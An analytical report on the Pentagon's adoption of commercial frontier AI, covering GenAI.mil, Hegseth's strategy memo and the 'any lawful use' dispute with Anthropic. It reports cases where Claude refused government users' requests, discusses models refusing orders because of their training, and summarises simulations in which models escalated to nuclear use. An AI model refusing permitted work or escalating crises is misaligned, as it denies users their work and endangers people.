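# How the Pentagon has justified adopting commercial frontier AI

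## What the Pentagon set up and bought, 2023 to 2026

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Since August 2023, the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has gone from studying this software to making it available to about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The models on its main platform come from private companies and include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Officials under two presidents have defended the change, sometimes for different reasons, and they repeatedly refer to a few offices, contracts and computer networks.

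In 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order rebranding the Department of Defense as the Department of War, and its press releases now use the name War Department. Officially changing the name would require an act of Congress (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

### The CDAO and the separate networks

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has led the department's adoption of data and AI since it began operating in June 2022. Its head, also called the CDAO, has changed often. Radha Plumb held the post in December 2024, Doug Matty in July 2025 and Cameron Stanley in September 2026. The CDAO (2025) describes its mission as accelerating adoption "from the boardroom to the battlefield". The office has also published cautions about generative AI, but because its job is to promote adoption, it is not a neutral assessor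 of whether the department should adopt the technology.

Much of what the office now promotes is frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Private companies build nearly all of them.

Where a model runs matters as much as which model it is. The department keeps information on separate networks according to the harm that disclosure could do. An unclassified network carries everyday business and "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. Secret information, whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, goes on a network called SIPR. Top-secret information, whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage, goes on JWICS. Special access programs restrict their material further.

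The department uses a parallel scale of "Impact Levels" for cloud services. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information up to secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as supporting "highly restricted data". Software also needs a security approval, called an authorization to operate, before it runs on a government network. Approval for one network does not carry over to a more secret one, so a logistics clerk can have ChatGPT on an unclassified machine while an intelligence analyst has no similar tool on a top-secret one.

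### Task Force Lima

The department's organized work on generative AI began with a two-page memo from Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, dated 10 August 2023. *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023) created Task Force Lima and put the CDAO in charge of it. The memo dealt mainly with large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT. Hicks wrote that they "unlock new opportunities, just as they pose significant new risks", and that the department faced "an imperative to explore" them while it worked out protections.

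She gave the task force five objectives: speed up promising projects; join scattered research efforts into one community; evaluate solutions against everything a new military tool affects, from doctrine and training to facilities and policy; educate the workforce and build a culture of responsible use; and coordinate the department's dealings with other agencies, foreign partners, universities, civil society and industry. Acceleration came first on that list, so the early phase involved more than study. But the task force could only advise, and other bodies made policy.

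The memo uses "responsible" or "responsibly" seven times, not counting the name of a council and the lists of each office's duties. The key phrase is "exploration and responsible fielding". Fielding is the military term for giving equipment to units, so Hicks had use in mind from the start. She set out a procedure in the memo but did not define "responsible" there. The task force would pass its lessons to the Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's components would coordinate their work on generative AI and could raise questions for senior leaders.

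Plumb closed the task force on 11 December 2024. She told reporters that it had reviewed hundreds of workflows and tasks and had finished in 12 months instead of the planned 18. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI 'cell' with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) pointed out that the original schedule would have delivered the recommendations in early 2025, after Plumb and the other Biden appointees had left office. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reported wide opportunities and serious technical limits. It recommended that the task force disband and that permanent offices take over its work.

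One of its recommendations dealt with employees who were risking leaks of sensitive information by putting queries to public AI services. The CDAO recommended expanding NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, experimental platforms that the department had secured for itself, as an alternative to "commercial and less secure models". A year later the department took a different approach to the same risk and brought a commercial model inside its own security boundary.

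### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

Plumb closed the task force and announced its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, on the same day. The CDAO would run the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley and other private technology hubs. The cell would run pilots in 15 areas that Task Force Lima had identified, which the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page sorts into two groups.

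Eight of the fifteen areas concern warfighting: command and control together with decision support (software that informs or recommends while a person decides), operational planning, logistics, weapons development and testing, uncrewed and autonomous systems, intelligence, information operations, and cyber operations. The other seven are what the department calls enterprise management: finance, human resources, supply chains, health care information, legal analysis and compliance, procurement, and software development with cybersecurity. Errors in a personnel form and in an operational plan have very different consequences, so an argument for using generative AI in one area may do little to support using it in another.

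The cell had $100 million from the research budgets of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Breaking Defense gave the division:

- $40 million for grants to small and non-traditional companies, about 400 of which had already applied;
- $35 million for four pilots of frontier models, two in support of frontline operations and two for back-office work;
- $20 million for computing power and test environments, or "sandboxes", with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle running one each;
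- $5 million for trials of generative AI within a quarterly series of experiments, in which the military's combatant commands try out new tools and report back.

Tools that performed well in testing and pleased their users would get money to expand. Plumb would not say when, telling reporters that the timing "really depends on the performance of the technology".

### The July 2025 awards

The department made a larger commitment seven months later, under the Trump administration. On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an agreement. The four ceilings total $800 million, eight times the cell's budget, but the amount each company receives depends on the work the department orders and can be far less.

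The money was for developing "agentic AI workflows", a term the office did not define in its announcement. An AI agent usually means a model that carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software, while a plain chatbot answers one request at a time. In a hypothetical case, an agent might pull maintenance records from a database, compare them with the parts in stock, draft an order and send it to a supply officer for approval.

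The CDAO called its policy "commercial-first". It reasoned that the department wanted the most advanced models, that private companies led their development, and that buying existing models would get them into use sooner than building equivalents. Matty, then head of the office, emphasized speed, saying commercially available products would "accelerate the use of advanced AI" in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The idea predated the Trump administration, as the CDAO under Biden appointees had already advised buying commercial products and reserving the department's own research for military tasks that those products could not handle.

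The weakness in this argument is that a model suited to commercial customers may not suit a combatant command. The office partly conceded this by also expecting the awards to help the companies "understand and address critical national security needs", which made the awards partly a payment for adapting to those needs.

At the time of the announcement, the office was already providing several commercial models by other routes. It provided them to combatant commands and headquarters staff through an Army workspace, and to other users inside existing data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence tool.

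### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a single website for commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, promised AI on the desktops of 3 million people within the week. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, by then part of Michael's research and engineering office, had led the work. The War Department (2025) said in its launch release that the purpose was an "AI-first" workforce and a "more efficient and battle-ready enterprise".

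*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some Pentagon employees suspected a cybersecurity test when a pop-up invited them to use the tool. Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that the invitation was real. Hegseth described the launch as a giant step toward "mass AI adoption" and wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routine "immediately". The site carries a reminder to double-check everything it produces.

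Gemini was cleared for Impact Level 5, so staff could use it with controlled unclassified information but not with classified information. In February 2026 the department announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that it would add ChatGPT. ChatGPT went live on 31 August together with Grok, and both were also cleared for Level 5. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the department intends ChatGPT Mil for "document-heavy unclassified work" such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, until a dispute over contract terms intervened.

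The next stage is classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. It gave a practical reason for signing so many, to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. Anthropic had already put its frontier models on these networks. Officials now wanted a choice of models at every level of classification, with GenAI.mil itself extended to the secret and more restricted environments. Federal News Network found no clear date for this in May. In late September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, still described it as a future step, saying the department was "going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPR, to JWICS and into special access programs.

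### How many people use it

*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports the fullest account of usage, which Mazol gave on 22 September 2026. About 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI before GenAI.mil. Since then, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel (57 percent) had used the platform. About half a million, or 17 percent of all personnel, were "power users" who seemed to be using it "pretty much every day".

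Other official statements do not match these numbers well. Mazol dated the 80,000 to the start of Trump's second term, in January 2025, but Michael, in remarks that DefenseScoop (2026) covered in June, dated it to December 2025. Michael also said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", three times Mazol's later estimate of near-daily users. He was probably quoting the total number of people who had ever used the site, since his figure falls between the total of 1.3 million in May and the nearly 1.7 million by 2 July that Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

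The latest claim is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed the figure in its title to the department's top AI officer. Anyone who used the site that week is also an all-time user, so the weekly figure cannot exceed the all-time figure if both are current and count individual people.

Mazol's total may have been out of date. It matches the count from early July, before ChatGPT and Grok became available and perhaps brought in several hundred thousand new users. Even so, two million users in one week would be two thirds of the workforce. The weekly figure may instead be a count of sessions, or of accounts on each model, in which case a person who tried both Gemini and Grok would be counted twice. Mazol's two figures are safer to use because he said what each one referred to.

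The count of AI agents is just as imprecise. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in April an official put the number staff had built on the platform at 100,000. About a week later, the War Department wrote of "hundreds of thousands". It also wrote that the platform was cutting many tasks "from months to days", but didn't name any of them. Login and agent counts show that people are trying the tools, but they don't measure whether the work got better.

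### From exploring to expecting

The condition for expanding use changed at each stage. Task Force Lima wanted pilots to build a deeper understanding of the technology's abilities and limits "before enterprise-wide deployment". Jon Elliott, deputy director of the Rapid Capabilities Cell, called the cell the "natural evolution" of that "exploration" in an interview for GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*. Under Plumb, expansion depended on how well the tools performed. Hegseth set no such test for individual users and wanted everyone to start at once and learn by doing. The department's January 2026 AI strategy followed within weeks and had acceleration as its theme.

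Some of this change has an innocent explanation. Commercial models improved a great deal between 2023 and late 2025, and the department opened GenAI.mil on its unclassified network, where mistakes tend to do less harm, with security clearance and free training. But the launch release contains no pilot results. The reasons it gives are global competition, efficiency and the president's mandate for AI superiority.

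By September 2026, mass use had raised concern about computing capacity. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," Stanley said at the conference where Mazol gave his figures, Harper reported. Stanley said capacity was short across the whole industry, and he wanted the department to match the size of a model to the job more deliberately.

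## The argument for speed and the warnings about reliability

Hegseth made the department's fullest case for rapid adoption in a six-page memo of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Most of the memo is a list of orders. The argument behind them runs roughly as follows:

1. Military AI is a race, and the side that adopts it faster will win.
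2. Private companies build the best models, so the department should buy them and keep buying the newest ones.
3. Delay costs more than error. In Hegseth's words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment usually means how far a model does what its developers and users intend.

Hegseth concludes that the department should start using new commercial models as soon as it can and remove its own rules where they get in the way. His conclusion depends most on the third premise, which has the least evidence.

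### A race to build and a race to use

The race argument predates this administration. In May 2023 John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposed calls for a six-month pause in AI development, arguing that it could help adversaries, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). Radha Plumb, who had made the growth of her pilots depend on how well the tools performed, also argued for speed after she left the CDAO. Defense One's *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025) reports her warning that the US might cede its technological superiority to China unless it developed and deployed AI faster. Hegseth has argued that "speed wins". In September 2026 Graham reported that Stanley had answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

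China is an ambitious rival in AI, and the evidence for this is good. The Cipher Brief cites the 2026 US threat assessment, which describes a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. China's military also uses commercial AI, including DeepSeek's, which it uses in a program to modernize its health care.

None of this shows how much a few months' lead in office software is worth in a war. Stanley was talking about developing AI, and the comparison with disarmament works less well for adopting it. A country that scraps its missiles needs years to rebuild them, but a department that waits three months for a chatbot can still buy it then, probably in a better version.

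The best reply is that people need time to learn new software, however quickly it arrives. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an unnamed official who refuses to see any product that staff have not run through AI at least once, partly "to force that learning, because it's a different skill". If learning is the bottleneck, early practice on low-risk work is valuable, which is a better argument for GenAI.mil than for hurrying models into operations.

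### Buying from whoever leads

Task Force Lima had already advised buying commercial models, and hardly anyone disputes that companies build the best ones. Vincent writes that after the department's break with Anthropic, whose models it had relied on for classified work, Emil Michael told reporters that being "solely reliant on one model" was a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. The supplier might have fallen behind, he said, because the leader changes every month, "maybe every week".

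This is a good reason to have several suppliers but a weaker reason to hurry any one of them, since a department that already has two strong models loses less by waiting for a third.

Buying commercially available models also has a drawback. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can extract the logic of the public models underlying the Pentagon's systems without breaking into those systems. The usual method is distillation, which trains a cheaper model on a strong model's answers to a great many questions. Michael shares some of the worry about misuse. According to Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, he called the weaponization of models concerning and said the companies were responsible for safeguarding them.

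A model sold to the public gives no army an exclusive advantage, so any lasting edge must come from the data, skill and computing power the buyer adds. Hegseth partly agrees. His memo lists two decades of "combat-proven operational data" among the things no other military can replicate.

### Delay against error

Hegseth did not estimate either of the risks he ranked. The department's best example of the benefits of speed comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order. Military Times (2026) reports that, according to the department's testimony to Congress in May, nine writers finished in six weeks, four to six times as fast as the much larger staff that traditionally needs six to nine months. But the order was for an exercise, the comparison is the department's own, and the figures don't measure the order's quality.

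Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, argued more specifically that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Going without the model carries a clear risk, because unpatched flaws stay open to attackers. Its users are also experts who can check whether a flaw is real before they act on it.

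The same error rate can be tolerable in one task and dangerous in another, depending on how well people can check the output. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 5 of every 100 documents (the numbers here are invented). When it drafts routine memos, a reviewer with a free afternoon catches nine mistakes in ten. One bad memo in 200 gets through, and someone probably corrects it the following week. When the model summarizes incoming reports for a commander who must decide within the hour, the officer checking the summary has ten minutes and catches only one mistake in five. Four summaries in 100 then reach the commander with a serious mistake, eight times the rate for the memos, and the commander may move troops because of one.

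Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

But urgency can also favor using a model. If the staff can't finish its own assessment before the commander has to decide, the alternative is a hurried human guess, which might be wrong more than 4 times in 100. In that case Hegseth's ranking could be right. To find out, the department would have to measure how often people and models err on each task under the same time pressure. The memo instead gives one ranking for everything from travel forms to what Hegseth calls "kill chain execution", the sequence of steps from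 finding a target to striking it.

### From argument to orders

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the department how fast to go. Three concern warfighting: Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI, Agent Network builds AI agents for battle management and decision support, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Two concern intelligence: Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant deals with deterrence. The last two are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, which covers agents for office work. Each project has a single leader, reports progress monthly and had six months to hold a first demonstration. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to pick at least three projects of its own to follow these.

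Other orders apply more widely:

- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules that do not come from an act of Congress. Many of the department's safeguards are rules that it wrote for itself.
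- The CDAO must measure how quickly the seven projects deploy their work, and must rank the wider group of AI projects "by speed and impact".
- Usage and "mission impact" will be the main basis for deciding which AI tools get money and which the department retires. Exercises without meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

Mission impact could be a demanding measure if it counted mistakes, but Hegseth left the CDAO to define it. Usage is far easier to measure, but a unit that rejects a tool because it is wrong for the job would get a low usage score.

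Michael has described taking the same attitude to the launch of GenAI.mil. In remarks that DefenseScoop reported in June, he said the rules on generative AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that".

### What Task Force Lima had warned

The department's earlier advice emphasized the technology's faults. Craig Martell, who then headed the CDAO, told a conference in May 2023 that he was "scared to death" about how people might use ChatGPT and similar models. He worried that the models write so fluently and authoritatively that readers believe them even when they are wrong.

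Task Force Lima's December 2024 summary raised the same concern in calmer terms. The CDAO listed four technical problems that should limit where the department used generative AI. Models hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. They lack explainability, so a user cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer. They also bring new security vulnerabilities. Finally, methods for testing the models were still limited. The task force accepted that the technology "will never be perfect", so it concluded that leaders must deploy it only where it is well suited.

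| Subject | Task Force Lima, December 2024 | Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Shortages already hold back the best pilots | Invest heavily in more capacity | Kept |
| Security approvals | Speed them up and accept them across the department | The same, with a board to clear delays | Kept and extended |
| Choice of task | Deploy only where generative AI is well suited | Give models to all three million personnel | Dropped |
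| Users | Must understand the limits before any safety- or security-critical use | No such condition | Dropped |
| Order of steps | Understand the technology, then deploy it across the department | Deploy it, collect feedback within days, then update | Reversed |
| Testing | Put test teams inside the pilots | Remove "blockers" connected with testing | Probably reversed |

The last row includes "probably" because Hegseth's sentence is ambiguous. He orders the department to "eliminate blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, security approvals, and "test and evaluation and certification". Taken literally, that means removing whatever slows testing down. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing itself among the obstacles.

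The memo's public text does not mention hallucination. Hegseth orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", which is the closest the memo comes to an accuracy standard, but his concern there is ideological "tuning", not ordinary factual mistakes. The same passage contains the lawful-use clause that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

Stanley appears to favor learning from users. A GovConWire profile of him includes a quotation about users reporting what is wrong with a tool, after which "we fix it, we deploy. End of story." This is a sensible way to fix crashes and clumsy menus, but it is less useful against hallucinations because users often cannot tell that anything is wrong.

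### How models behave in simulated crises

Models have improved since Task Force Lima reported, so some of its findings may be out of date. But planning takes judgment as well as accurate facts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested the judgment of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash by having them play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, 329 turns in all. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or surrender. Simulations may not predict behavior in a real war, and without human players in the same games it is hard to say how unusual the result is. The models are also no longer the newest, and the department may run different versions. Still, the results give some reason to test a model's recommendations separately from its factual accuracy.

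### The 30-day rule meets security testing

Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil was an early test of the 30-day rule. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on a version for sensitive unclassified information began in February 2026, and that in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in "early July". It went live on 31 August.

A former defense official told Nextgov that the process is "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment where the model will run, which involves finding computing power, tracking users and their permissions, and assembling data. Meanwhile, the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

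Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil launched with 5.4 Terra, although OpenAI's latest model was GPT-5.6 Terra, which a source promised "soon". OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 on 5 March (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*). If the Terra version came out at the same time, it was 179 days old when the department's staff first got it, about six times Hegseth's limit. A department official still described the launch as "moving at wartime speed".

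This doesn't prove that the rule is unworkable, because much of the delay probably came from building the environment for the first time. Replacing one model with another inside it should be quicker, so the time GPT-5.6 Terra takes to arrive will be a fairer test of the rule.

The delay shows that the department kept its security checks even when they added months, which is reassuring given what Hegseth wrote about blockers. But the checks the former official described covered intrusion and escape, so a model could pass them and still make up a regulation.

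Staff may need AI that connects to their other software more than they need the newest model. Another official told Vincent that the department should "not oversell where we are". Using a personal Claude subscription at home, this official finished in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil does not connect to email or other software.

Computing capacity also appears to be a limit. Stanley was worried about it, and Task Force Lima had reported the same shortage almost two years earlier. Harper reported that Stanley wanted models "fit for purpose" to cut the cost of inference, the computing a model uses each time it answers.

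Stanley's caution is hard to reconcile with the memo he has to carry out. The memo rewards heavy use and requires the latest models, which are often not the cheapest to run, while he wants staff to stop using a large model where a small one would do. His "fit for purpose" is close to Task Force Lima's "well suited", though he reached it by considering cost.

### Trump's order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which restored some of the missing language on reliability and kept the same urgency. It replaced the Biden-era memorandum that Task Force Lima had worked under, and it covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon.

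Trump told agencies to give national security staff wide access to the best frontier models "without delay". The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that government staff get new models from several suppliers quickly and no longer lag behind the public.

On reliability, agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must carry out "rigorous" testing. The other requirements include:

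- a plan, due within 90 days, for more computing power and for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money;
- standard methods for testing AI in national security, due within 120 days;
- a curriculum that teaches staff the limitations of AI as well as its capabilities;
- partnerships with companies to protect their models, including from distillation;
- an update to the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

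Commentators have read the order in opposite ways. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the order and another on AI security from the same week. The text partly supports both readings, since it puts more emphasis on speed than Biden's memorandum does and more on caution than Hegseth's memo does. Trump did not say whether speed or caution should take priority when a model is ready for release but its testing is unfinished.

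Which models qualify also depends on how officials read the order's definition of reliability, the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A strict official could exclude every current language model, since none answers open questions without failure, while one who required only a usable first draft could approve nearly any of them. The testing methods might settle what "as required" means for each kind of work, but White House officials review them first, and the order calls for publishing them only "where appropriate".

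## "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth told his staff to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's rules on what customers may do with its model. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

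Under that language, the department may use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's usage policy says. Hegseth did not say who would settle a dispute over whether a use is lawful. Presumably the department's own lawyers would, unless a court or Congress stepped in.

The order is broad because a usage policy fails Hegseth's test if it might limit a lawful use. A supplier could still forbid customers from designing nerve agents, which US law also forbids, but it could not forbid autonomous weapons, because no US law bans them outright.

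### "Responsible AI" redefined

Hegseth put the clause in a paragraph that he said would clarify "responsible AI", under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Unlike Hicks, who had tied the word "responsible" to a review procedure, he tied it to the product. He wrote that the department must not use models with restrictive usage policies, or models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses". He also wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion had no place in the department. The paragraph does not mention testing, accountability or harm to civilians, which are what people usually mean by responsible military AI.

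The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for purchases. Such benchmarks are hard to set because an examiner can check a model's answer about the range of a missile, but there is no agreed answer to whether a past war was justified. The CDAO also can't just look for tuning, since companies tune every commercial chatbot to follow instructions, so it would have to distinguish tuning that distorts answers from tuning that makes them useful.

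It is unclear whether the CDAO finished the benchmarks by April or whether every AI contract contained the new clause by July. But the department's negotiators were insisting on "any lawful use" months before either deadline.

### Who can change a limit

A limit on military AI can come from the law, the department's own policy or a supplier's contract. The most important issue in this dispute is who can lift that limit.

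| Source of the limit | Example | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches | Congress for statutes; for the Constitution, only an amendment or a new reading by the courts |
| Department policy | The directive on autonomous weapons | The department |
| Supplier's contract | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | The supplier, by agreeing to new terms |

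Officials said they did not want to do what Anthropic prohibited. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But a spokesman's statement is not binding and a later secretary can rewrite a policy, whereas a contractual ban would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to drop it.

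The two sides also disagreed about how much surveillance the law forbids. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records, public posts and purchase histories for millions of people. A team of analysts could follow a few hundred of them, while a model could write a profile of everyone. If no law forbids combining the records, "any lawful use" permits this profiling.

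### How the talks failed

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company had loosened its policy for the department, which by January 2026 could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then one of the July 2025 awards.

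The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Emil Michael by email from December to March, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

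Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then said that if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

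Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company.

The department completed the formal paperwork on 3 March, relying on the defense procurement statute 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei more contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later.

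### The department's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument is that voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws they must follow, so an unelected supplier that forbids a lawful use takes over part of a decision that belongs to them. The department also worried that a restricted model might fail during an operation.

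Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A seller who declines to offer certain terms does not usually gain a veto over the buyer, who can buy from someone else.

Michael complained in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits. If he described the offer accurately, it was a bad one, because a commander under fire can't wait for a company to answer a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy and this offer of exceptions.

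The evidence that Claude might fail during an operation is mixed. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. As Lin noted, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

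Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. He said the dispute left the department unsure that the model would perform. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

Anthropic also could not have enforced its two bans by switching Claude off. It cannot see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. If a commander had broken the usage policy, the result would have been a contract dispute, and Claude would have kept running. Michael at first declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk of the company tampering with a future update, and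 the department's lawyers told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

A model could still refuse an order because of its training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, and Claude might apply them in a situation that nobody tested. The lawful-use clause does little about this risk, because signing a contract does not retrain a model. The department's lawyers came close to conceding this when they argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Testing is a more direct remedy, and the department and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it.

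Lin treated the department's freedom to choose another supplier as undisputed, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many others to choose from. The department replied that dropping Anthropic as a direct supplier would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to it, which is a fair concern when software is embedded several layers deep. Lin pointed out that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memo justifying the designation, and that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she quoted exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and Claude may count as one. Even so, the department could have written a ban on Claude into the contracts where it mattered, without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

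Trump later addressed the fear of a supplier shutting down its model more narrowly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that his June memorandum required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on. The rule covers every supplier and doesn't require anyone to decide whether a company is hostile.

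### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two bans. It refused to allow Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because the model was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from second-guessing the military's expertise.

A model's developer knows a great deal about how it fails. But the military knows more about a weapon's sensors, rules of engagement and human operators, and the department runs its own tests. Anthropic's stated reason for the ban would also no longer apply if models became reliable enough, so a contract could have tied the limit to a test that both sides accepted.

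The ban on mass surveillance does not depend on reliability in the same way. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Better models would make this problem worse.

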